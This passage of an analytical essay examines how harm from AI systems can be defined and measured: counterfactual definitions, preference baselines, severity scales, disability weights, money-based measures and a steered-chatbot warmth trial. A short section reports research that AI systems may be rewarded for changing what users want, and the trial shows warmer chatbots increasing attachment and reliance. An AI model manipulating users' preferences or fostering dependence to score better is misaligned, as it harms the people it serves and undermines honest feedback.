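For uncertain outcomes, they start with expected harm, then let the analyst replace each probability with a weight that reflects how people treat it. In their example, a self-driving car at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its passenger on a trip, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves the risk. Expected harm is lower for the slower car, but most buyers want the faster one. The weighting reproduces their choice by treating a chance of one in two million as zero. That may describe buyers well, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because a very low p is supposed to limit rare disasters.

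One way to measure harm to a population is to add up the harm to individuals, then add a penalty if the average harm within any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. A policy that harms 1,000 people scattered at random then counts as less harmful than one that harms 1,000 people in a single poor neighborhood. Someone has to draw up the list in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

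### Where the two camps disagree

Both camps agree that Treatment 2 is worse than Treatment 1, but Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16 percent for Treatment 1 and 20 percent for Treatment 2, rather than 0 and 10. They count every death that Treatment 2 causes, including deaths of patients the disease would have killed. They also compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20 percent who die on Treatment 1, four in five would have survived on Treatment 2, which gives 16 percent. They take a cured patient as the default because effective treatments exist. They object that if the default were no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody would harm nobody.

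They also object to using any default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did the same thing as the default, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that someone asking whether the drug is harmful should compare it with no drug.

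Their own counterexample is an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the causal definition lets an analyst hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The version of the counterfactual definition that handles cases like Batman's lets the analyst exclude certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result.

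No counterfactual or causal definition gives the intuitive answer in every case without the analyst's help. The counterfactual version is easier for a verifier to work with. Deciding whether harm occurred under the causal version probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, although its inventors expect most practical models to be small. More recent work keeps the same structure. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines the harm of one action relative to another.

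### Utilities and baselines

Both definitions take the utilities and the baseline as given. For a broken leg, hardly anyone disputes either, because nearly everyone prefers an unbroken leg and the obvious comparison is the leg just before the break. AIS graders never have to state a baseline because they can assume an uninjured body.

Bodily injury can be formalized without utilities. A crash engineer can pick one grade of injury and estimate the probability of an injury at least that severe, which requires only a ranking. Comparing harms of different sizes requires more than a ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak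 antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

Strong antibiotics harm at most half the patients compared with no treatment, and weak ones harm at most half compared with strong ones. Someone who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many people as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment, so the same rule would lead back to no treatment. Counting harmed patients this way gives losing a cure the same weight as gaining a minor side effect.

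Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce a circular ranking. But the ranking of the options then depends entirely on the utilities chosen. They give two sets of utilities that both put the six possible outcomes in the same uncontroversial order. One set makes strong antibiotics the best of the three options and no treatment the worst, and the other reverses the ranking. Ordering the outcomes by badness is therefore not enough to rank the options, though doctors and economists have ways of eliciting utilities from patients.

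The woman who left her job on a chatbot's advice, and is poorer but says she is happier, might once have rated her old life 0.8 and her new one 0.4, and now rate them 0.3 and 0.7. The chatbot harmed her by 0.4 according to her old ratings and benefited her by 0.4 according to her new ones. If each life is rated by the preferences she has while living it, the harm is 0.1, assuming she used the same scale both times. The formulas don't determine which answer is right, because they use a single fixed utility function. An analyst could make her new preferences part of the outcome, but would then need to say how good it is for her to have them.

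The choice of which preferences to judge an AI system by has practical consequences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that current training methods may reward AI systems for unduly influencing people. If a system is judged by what users want afterwards, it can do better by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that a system that shapes preferences helps produce the signals it is trained on.

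A common repair to preference-based definitions of harm is to use the preferences a person would have if she knew more. This helps if a chatbot lied to her about her job prospects. It doesn't help if she knew all the facts and came to care about different things, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls genuine value change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that telling legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones requires understanding how the change came about. So a definition of harm for this case needs a theory of legitimate influence, which the mathematics does not provide. A definition that covers broken legs doesn't need such a theory, because people don't come to prefer having a broken leg.

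When a worker loses her living to a cheaper product, the dispute is about which loss to call harm. Everyone agrees that the unit is money, and an economist could estimate most of the sums. Say a translator loses $20,000 a year after a company releases translation software. Compared with a world without the software, the harm in the first year is $20,000. If the default is that nobody owes her their business, the harm is zero, as with the waiter who had no reason to expect a tip. If a rival would have released the same software a month later, then compared with a world where the company never launched, she loses one month's income from that work, about $1,700. An analyst who holds the rival's absence fixed gets $20,000 again.

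Summing gains and losses over people can hide a large loss to one group. If 100 translators lose $20,000 each and a million customers save $3 each, the total is a gain of $1 million. A penalty for concentrated harm could reverse this, but only if the specification listed translators as a group. A specification that counted every lost dollar of income as harm would also forbid many useful inventions, since most of them reduce somebody's income.

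When the harm is to an electorate, both the utilities and the baseline are in dispute. Suppose the fake video of the minister changes the result of an election. Voters who wanted the winner got the outcome they preferred, so the formulas record a benefit to them. If they are the majority, adding up everyone's utilities can make the fraud count as a net benefit. An analyst could assign utility to how the election was conducted, but would still have to choose a baseline, which might be the same campaign without this video, a campaign without any AI-generated material, or one in which every voter had heard the truth. Parties will tend to favor whichever baseline suits them.

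Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about defaults, for example over whether a doctor who helps a suffering patient to die has done harm. Their definition shows what the disagreement is about, which could help a judge after the event, but a verifier needs one answer before the system runs. ARIA's 2026 program thesis takes the system doing nothing as the default. This works for an AI that makes videos. For an AI that filters them, doing nothing lets every fake through, so even a very poor filter would count as harmless.

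Some political harms have an agreed baseline. In a democracy, people of all parties accept, at least officially, that every eligible voter may cast one ballot and that officials must count it. If a faulty system removes 5,000 eligible people from the voter roll, an official can count the people harmed without knowing how any of them would have voted.

### Harm as crossing a boundary

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, has explored an approach that might avoid utilities altogether. It rests on what he called in 2022 the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which concerns features of the possible futures in a world model. People can understand what each feature means, and its value is zero if nothing has gone wrong and negative otherwise. He conjectures that AI systems can keep some set of these features near zero, and that doing so makes it very likely that humanity survives. If so, engineers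 would not need to teach an AI everything people value before using it. He gives the example of a listener, who can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels without understanding anything about music.

The leading candidates for such features are violations of boundaries around people. One formal tool is the Markov blanket, which *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes as the set of variables that mediate all statistical interaction between an agent and its environment. For a human body, these would include the skin and the senses. A knife or a virus crosses the boundary from outside, while cancer develops inside it. A rule against violations would therefore forbid an AI from killing people or starting a pandemic, but would not require it to cure cancer.

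This rule fits a broken leg well, since the blow comes from outside and nobody has to measure the pain. But it needs additions even for bodily injury. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online exchange, Dalrymple points out that a surgeon also cuts through the skin, so the formalism has to allow for consent. A commenter asks how much of a toxin someone may put into another person before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. Toxicologists answer such questions with dose-response curves, which bring back the measurement of harm that boundaries seemed to make unnecessary.

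Whether persuasion crosses a boundary depends on how one reads the definition. Speech reaches a person through the ears, which are part of the Markov blanket, and influence that passes through the blanket in the normal way does not breach it in the statistical sense. On this reading, neither a message urging suicide nor years of manipulation is a violation. If any outside influence that changes the inside counts as a violation, then saying "good morning" is one too. To match intuition, the definition must distinguish proper from improper ways of changing someone's mind, which requires the same theory of legitimate influence as the case of changed preferences.

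Consent is less useful for defining harm to the mind than for defining bodily injury. A surgical patient agrees to a particular cut, but someone who agrees to talk with a chatbot has not agreed to every belief she may hold afterwards. She can hardly consent in advance to a manipulation that works only if she doesn't notice it. The boundary of a mind is also less fixed than skin. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* quotes a view that it is negotiable and can move over time. If an AI assistant can become part of a person's mind, a software update to it might count as an intrusion.

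According to another comment in the exchange, the boundaries of property and communities depend on law and custom. The translator's lost income crosses no obvious boundary, and whether foreign campaign videos violate an electorate's boundary depends on where the law draws it. None of this refutes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is only about humanity's survival. An AI could meet that standard and still leave many people depressed, unemployed or misinformed.

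### Does incomplete mean impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can ever specify harm completely. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of harm, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain it is whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information, I(O; I), measures how much of this uncertainty a specification removes. Young's theorem states that the second is always smaller than the first:

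I(O; I) < H(O)

In the proof sketch, true harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A specification that captured harm perfectly would fully determine it, which contradicts that premise.

Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so the open question is whether the two can be equal. They are equal whenever the specification settles every case correctly, and being external does not prevent that, just as a photocopy can contain every word of the original. Young's first step assumes that the specification misses something, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. Young also proposes to test the inequality by measuring how much people disagree about harm, but their disagreement is not the same as uncertainty about the truth.

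A better argument in the paper is that people mean different things by "harm". Some include emotional distress and others don't, so anyone who defines harm formally has to choose, and the definition will be incomplete by somebody's standards, as the electorate case also suggests. But people can sometimes settle this disagreement by convention, as the AIS experts did. Young allows that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, which makes the obstacle a matter of degree.

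A specification of harm can be useful even if it is incomplete, as the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is. Some skulls survive blows with a higher HIC than blows that break others, so the HIC does not determine whether a particular head will be injured. At the legal limit, the risk of serious injury is 11 percent, which leaves about half a bit of uncertainty for each head. Regulators can still use the curve that relates HIC to risk, because P(H > h) ≤ p only requires a limit on the probability of harm above h, not knowledge of which heads will be injured.

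Young proposes the ratio I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger, but this can mislead. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's draft messages are harmful. One filter blocks all of these along with 30 percent of the harmless messages. Another blocks 90 percent of the harmful messages and nothing else. The first filter scores about 0.21 and the second about 0.86, although only the second lets any harmful messages through. The ratio penalizes both kinds of error, whereas a conservative specification deliberately accepts more errors of one kind.

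*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more careful result of the same kind, a lower limit on how much information about people's real values a reward function must contain for an agent pursuing it to perform above a safety threshold. That limit can be prohibitively high. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that knowing how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about the next. Harms are usually more regular, and someone who knows that a broken left leg is bad can guess that a broken right leg is too. The result is a warning against giving capable agents open-ended objectives, and is less relevant to a limit on one measurable harm.

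*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts routinely leave cases uncovered, sometimes deliberately, because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more. It advises assuming that the gap between a reward function and what people want will remain, and designing for it. Renegotiation works best when the damage shows early and can be undone. A company can compensate a translator for a year's lost income, but if a video influences an election, nobody can rerun it with the same voters as if they had never seen the video.

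## Severity scales, survey weights and prices

The formal definitions of harm need a utility for each outcome, and a safety proof needs a level h that the harm should not exceed. No device directly measures these values for most non-physical harms, so researchers survey people. They ask patients how they have felt lately, members of the public which of two imaginary people is healthier, and experts how bad a rigged election is compared with a thousand deaths. How the answers can be used depends on the kind of scale they form.

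### Ranks and quantities

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much their numbers can change without losing information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can change in any way that keeps their order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the steps are equal, so only the zero point and the size of the unit can change.

AIS grades are ordinal, so comparing their averages is unreliable. If two people in car A have injuries of grades 1 and 5, and two people in car B have injuries of grades 3 and 4, the averages are 3 and 3.5, and car A looks safer. If the grades 1 to 6 are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which preserves their order, the averages become 8.5 and 6, and car B looks safer. The share of people with an injury of grade 3 or worse is the same under both numberings (half in car A, everyone in car B), so a safety limit can use that share.

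Physicists can show that length is more than a ranking by laying rods end to end. Nobody can combine two people's distress this way, and the physicist Norman Campbell doubted that psychologists could measure anything in the proper sense. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and John Tukey, a statistician, proposed another method, conjoint measurement, which applies where two factors together produce an outcome. It uses only judgments about which combination produces more. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the examples of momentum, which depends on mass and velocity, and loudness, which depends on a sound's intensity and frequency.

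Here is how it might work for insults. Researchers vary how nasty an insult is (mild, moderate or severe) and who sees it (only the victim, her friends, or everyone online), then ask people to rank the nine combinations by how distressing they are. If nastiness and audience each add a fixed amount of distress, the ranking has to obey certain rules. One of them, double cancellation, looks like this:

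- mild + friends ≥ moderate + private
- moderate + online ≥ severe + friends
- therefore mild + online ≥ severe + private

Adding the first two lines gives the third, because "moderate" and "friends" appear on both sides and cancel. So if people agree with the first two lines but find a severe insult in private worse than a mild one online, distress is not a sum of contributions from nastiness and audience, and no renumbering can make it one. If the ranking passes this test and meets a few more technical conditions, Luce and Tukey proved that nastiness, audience and distress can be measured on an interval scale without a physical unit.

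Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychologists seldom test whether attributes such as depression or intelligence are quantities. Instead, he says, they add up questionnaire answers and treat the total as a quantity.

One reply is that psychologists indirectly test whether a trait fits an interval scale when they fit the Rasch model. The model gives the probability that a person says yes to a question as e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b)), where θ is the person's level of the trait and b is the level the question calls for. Wright, in *Fundamental Measurement*, quotes a 1977 result that when the model fits, the cancellation rule holds and people and questions share one interval scale. Michell answers that the spacing then comes entirely from the randomness in people's answers. If everyone said yes to exactly the questions below their level, researchers could only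 rank people, so they would learn less from perfectly consistent answers than from noisy ones.

Other psychologists reply that scales can be useful without measuring quantities in Michell's sense. Such scales are good enough for a limit of the form P(H > h) ≤ p, but not for adding harms up or weighing them against benefits.

### Measuring the right thing

A scale with equal steps can still measure the wrong thing. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to something observable. The measurement instruments are tools such as questionnaires, guidelines for human raters or software classifiers, and the measurements are the numbers they produce.

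The main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, researchers might choose a few groups and a list of patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They might then train human raters to find the patterns, and add up the counts. Separating the definition from the measurement lets people who object to the definition argue about it without understanding the software. For instance, a user from one of the groups might point out that the list omits common slurs.

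Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid, including whether it predicts what it should. They also say researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. Crash researchers, who face the same requirement, met it for the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) by comparing its injury-risk curve with real crashes.

In practice this work is often missing. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who test language models for text that demeans or ignores social groups. All 12 had rejected published instruments, and no more than two used the same one. One had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. The same person described getting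 a score and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?", a question a crash engineer can answer from the injury curve.

### Depression from 0 to 27

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), which Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams published in 2001, is among the most widely used severity scales for depression. It asks how often the patient has been bothered over the last two weeks by nine problems, including little interest in doing things, poor sleep, and thoughts of being better off dead. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20.

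Adding the answers treats the nine problems as interchangeable. A patient who sleeps badly, feels tired and has no appetite nearly every day scores 9, the same as a patient who feels hopeless, feels like a failure and thinks of suicide nearly every day. Both fall just below the usual cutoff of 10, so doctors look at the question about suicide separately.

Kroenke and his colleagues checked the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire against mental health professionals' interviews with 580 patients. A score of 10 or more identified 88 percent of those with major depression and wrongly flagged 12 percent of those without it. Because most people don't have major depression, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber those correctly identified. If 7 percent of a chatbot's 10,000 users have major depression, the questionnaire would, at those rates, flag 616 of them and 1,116 people who don't have it.

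A developer couldn't keep a promise that at most 1 percent of users will score 10 or more, because about 12 percent would do so even if nobody had major depression, assuming the clinic figures carry over. The developer would instead have to limit how far users' scores rise relative to those of similar people who don't use the chatbot. The PHQ-9 gives h a definite meaning, but the developer must still choose a baseline, and the questionnaire doesn't measure what the chatbot did to the user.

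### Depression against a broken leg

The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, rates physical and mental illnesses on one scale. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A year lived with a condition weighted 0.4 counts as 0.4 healthy years lost.

The weights come from surveys of about 60,000 people. In the main part, interviewers described two imaginary people in a few plain words and asked which was healthier. One might have a broken leg, and the other constant sadness, poor sleep and occasional thoughts of self-harm. A statistical model then estimated how far apart the conditions were in severity from how much respondents disagreed. If they split evenly, the two conditions are equally bad. If 84 percent choose the same person, the conditions are one standard deviation apart, since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

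This gives the spacing but doesn't connect it to death. To make that connection, some respondents compared a program that saved 1,000 people from a quick death with one that prevented a lasting illness in a larger number. If people judge that preventing 2,500 cases of the illness is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the weight of the illness is 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4.

Joshua Salomon, Juanita Haagsma and colleagues published these weights in 2015:

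| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Broken shin or kneecap, short term | 0.050 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 |
| Broken hip, short term | 0.258 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 |

A month of moderate depression has about eight times the severity weight of a month with a newly broken shin. This comparison is the best evidence that people can place psychological and bodily harm on the same scale, and that psychological harm isn't always milder.

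The weights are less precise than they look, and they depend on how each condition is described. The uncertainty interval for moderate depression runs from 0.267 to 0.531, so moderate depression could be about as bad as a broken hip or twice as bad. An earlier round of the study gave complete hearing loss a weight of 0.033. After the researchers rewrote the description to mention trouble communicating and the worry and loneliness that often follow, the weight rose to 0.215.

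The surveys asked who was healthier, a narrower question than who was worse off. The study has no weight for losing a job, a vote or a reputation, since a person may lose any of these and still be healthy. A verifier can use a weight to determine how much a case of depression would count, but not how likely a chatbot is to cause one.

### Money

Money is a natural unit for economic harm, with equal steps and a true zero. Economists also use it to value other kinds of loss. Their usual measure is the compensating variation, the amount someone would need after a change to be as well off as before. If a woman would need $5,000 to be as well off after her medical records were published, the harm is $5,000 by this measure.

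Dollars still aren't a measure of harm, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. A common assumption is that utility grows with the logarithm of income. Losing $1,000 then costs:

- ln(20,000) − ln(19,000) ≈ 0.051 for someone with an income of $20,000
- ln(200,000) − ln(199,000) ≈ 0.005 for someone with an income of $200,000

With a logarithmic curve, the loss weighs about ten times as much on the poorer person. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses a steeper curve, which makes the ratio about 20.

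The problem also affects the price of harms that involve no money. Suppose a humiliating fake video lowers each person's utility by 0.05. The poorer one would need about $1,025 in compensation, and the richer one about $10,250. A specification that limited total compensation would treat harming the richer person as ten times worse, although the two suffer equally.

Correcting for income can turn a net gain into a net loss. In the earlier example, 100 translators lost $20,000 each and a million customers saved $3 each, for a net gain of $1 million. If the translators used to earn $40,000 and the customers earn $50,000, then in logarithmic utility the customers gain about 60 in total (1,000,000 × 3 / 50,000) and the translators lose about 69 (100 × ln 2), so the software does net harm. This calculation assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which many economists are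 reluctant to assume.

Some losses may have no price. Some people will refuse to name a sum they would accept to give up their vote permanently, and the compensating variation is then undefined. Even for a lost job, the missing wages don't include the effects of unemployment on a person's health and standing.

Still, economic harm comes closest of the four non-physical harms to what a verifier needs. Once a world model predicts how many creditworthy applicants a lender's system will reject, and the size of the loans they will be refused, the losses can be calculated by arithmetic.

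### Severity tables for AI

People who track AI incidents have tried to grade every kind of harm at once. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first divides harm into two types. Tangible harm is material, so others can observe and verify it, as with a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, though its effects sometimes can. If a child watches a violent video and cries, a bystander sees the tears but not the harm, and the child could be harmed without crying.

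Lost income counts as tangible harm even though it isn't physical. One system can also cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used software to detect child benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. Their debts were a tangible harm, and the unequal treatment of immigrants, who were accused disproportionately, was an intangible one. Hoffmann and Frase separate the two types because people agree more readily about tangible harm. They left severity for a later version of their framework.

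Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, needed severity levels for a survey of 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030. A table defined the levels in ten areas, four of which appear here in shortened form:

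| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities | Contained leak of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Leak affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Leak affecting up to 1 million |
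| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Leak affecting over 1 million |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

Reading across a row gives strange results. A leak of 2,000 people's identifiable data is at the same level as a crash that kills 50. The fake video of the minister, if it counts as election interference, is rated a minor harm, like a theft of $20,000. None of the ten areas covers psychological harm.

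Saeri and colleagues adapted the table from the CSET framework and from severity scales by Simon Mylius, a researcher on AI incidents. They tested it with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it. Afterward they raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some existing problems, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left the table with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. They acknowledge that the columns may not match, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

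The experts gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, and false information 12.8 percent. According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, experts had to rate each risk by the highest level that any type of harm reached. So "catastrophic" may mean a million deaths to one expert and a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, to another. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the table could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

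The study also reports average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which raises the same problem as averaging AIS grades. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers, averages 3.49, and power centralization averages 3.47. Power centralization has the higher chance of catastrophe, at 18.0 percent against 16.6 percent. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is very informative.

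### Deaths, dollars and jobs

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, go further and give explicit exchange rates between harms. Their method comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers estimate the probability and severity of each accident. Their six levels start at these values:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more |
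|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living |

The death figures in the table are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The products start at 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this method, which isn't derived from any property of harm, because they wanted levels that grow faster and faster to reflect how the effects of AI can cascade through society. They chose the starting point to give practical sizes.

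They then converted deaths into other harms. At most levels one death equals $10 million, or 300 people out of work for a year, so one person's year of unemployment counts as about $33,000. The $10 million is close to the figure US agencies use when they value safety rules. Such figures come from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That method is reasonable for valuing a guardrail, but a war that kills 3.5 million people is far outside the range of risks it is based on.

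Three entries break the pattern. At $10 million per death, level 4 should start at $400 billion of damage, and level 5 should start at about a billion unemployed people instead of 15,000. Both are probably mistakes, noticeable only because most of the other entries follow a rule. Level 6 should start at $5,000 trillion instead of $400 trillion, but that would be far more than everything people own. Road data showed that the BrIC curve for head injury was very inaccurate, but no comparable data could show that a job is worth more or less than a three-hundredth of a life.

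The two tables are also inconsistent with each other. In the Delphi table, catastrophe begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, one hundredth of the usual rate in the other table.

The political entries are even more doubtful. Wisakanto and colleagues give the Iraq War and Brexit as examples of level 4, which starts at 40,000 deaths. Many British voters wanted Brexit and would deny that it was a harm.

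The method supplies the pairs of h and p that a specification needs. Another table combines severity with probability into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 1 in 10 chance of a level 1 harm gets a 4, and so does a 1 in 100,000 chance of a level 4 harm. A regulator could require every risk to stay below 4, and a verifier could in principle check this. The requirement would then depend on all of the table's trade-offs between severity and probability.

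In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) avoid exchange rates between harms. They point out that people who grade the same incident often give it different severities, so precise scores are often arbitrary. Their measure uses only the order of the severity levels and how concentrated each kind of harm is in a few of those levels. It can help a regulator decide what to look at first, but not how many leaks are as bad as one death.

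Others have added the missing kinds of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model to grade reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now grades 13 kinds of harm, including psychological and epistemic harm, on five levels. It reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a fair standard for consistency, although the model and the experts can share a mistaken idea of what counts as severe. The tracker rates single incidents, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

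### Harm that keeps widening

The words in a severity scale also need to keep their meaning. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way concepts related to harm widen over time, which can mean including milder cases or new kinds of cases.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give bullying as an example of concept creep. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. It later spread to acts that were neither intentional nor repeated, and to shunning, workplaces and the internet. They argue that "safety" in AI has widened in the same two ways. Engineers traditionally used the word for damage to health, property and the environment, but in AI it now covers systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing.

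Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this is progress. A wider concept can bring attention to suffering that people used to ignore, but it can also make ordinary unhappiness look like illness and severe cases seem less serious.

A safety proof can become misleading when the meaning of its terms changes. Suppose a company proves in 2026 that its chatbot causes "serious distress" in at most one user in 10,000. If by 2036 people use the phrase for milder states, the proof will still hold, but readers will think it covers those states. Official definitions also change. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association removed a rule that had kept most people from being diagnosed with major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death. Some mourners therefore came to count as ill without feeling any worse.

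The AIS has been revised several times, so careful injury researchers name the version they used. A specification for psychological harm could likewise cite a fixed questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, and a fixed cutoff. But the way people answer the questionnaire may still change over time. Someone who has learned to think of a bad week as depression may tick "nearly every day" where her grandmother would have ticked "several days".

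## Randomized trials and simulated patients: psychological harm

Researchers can measure how depressed someone is with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. To draw a dose-response curve for psychological harm, they also need an exposure they can set, so that they can give people different amounts and compare the results. In a drug trial, they can measure the dose by weight, but a conversation with a chatbot has no obvious unit of dose, and what the chatbot says depends on what the person types.

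In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a way to increase or decrease a chatbot's relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot behaves like someone who wants to be the user's friend, for example by joking, expressing emotions and gradually revealing more about itself.

### An adjustable amount of warmth

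A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer of the network to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward a trait. To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. A computer then searched for the vector that made the first kind more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The dose is the number λ that multiplies the vector:

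new activations = old activations + λ × vector

The model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest at +1, and is cold and formal at −1.

Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models given only instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. In a separate test, 297 people found the AI steadily more relationship-seeking and hardly less coherent as λ rose.

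For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomly assigned people to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

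The table compares people who had either warm version with people who had either cold version. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

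All of these differences except the one for helpfulness are statistically significant. But the warm AI's lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. End-of-week sadness rose in every group, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

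### A curve that rises and falls

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm AI may put people off, as almost-human robots do.

A legal limit of 700 on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) works because every lower value is safer. But a rule that λ may not exceed 0.5 would permit the dose that produces the most attachment. If a regulator capped attachment instead, the permitted doses would form two ranges, one on each side of the peak. A company could comply by making its chatbot either colder or so effusive that it puts users off.

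A verifier can handle such a curve by finding its highest point within the range of doses the system might reach. This requires the whole curve, whereas for head injury the value at the upper limit is enough. Average doses also become misleading. If half of a company's users get an AI at 0 and the other half get one at 1, the average is 0.5, but no user is at the peak.

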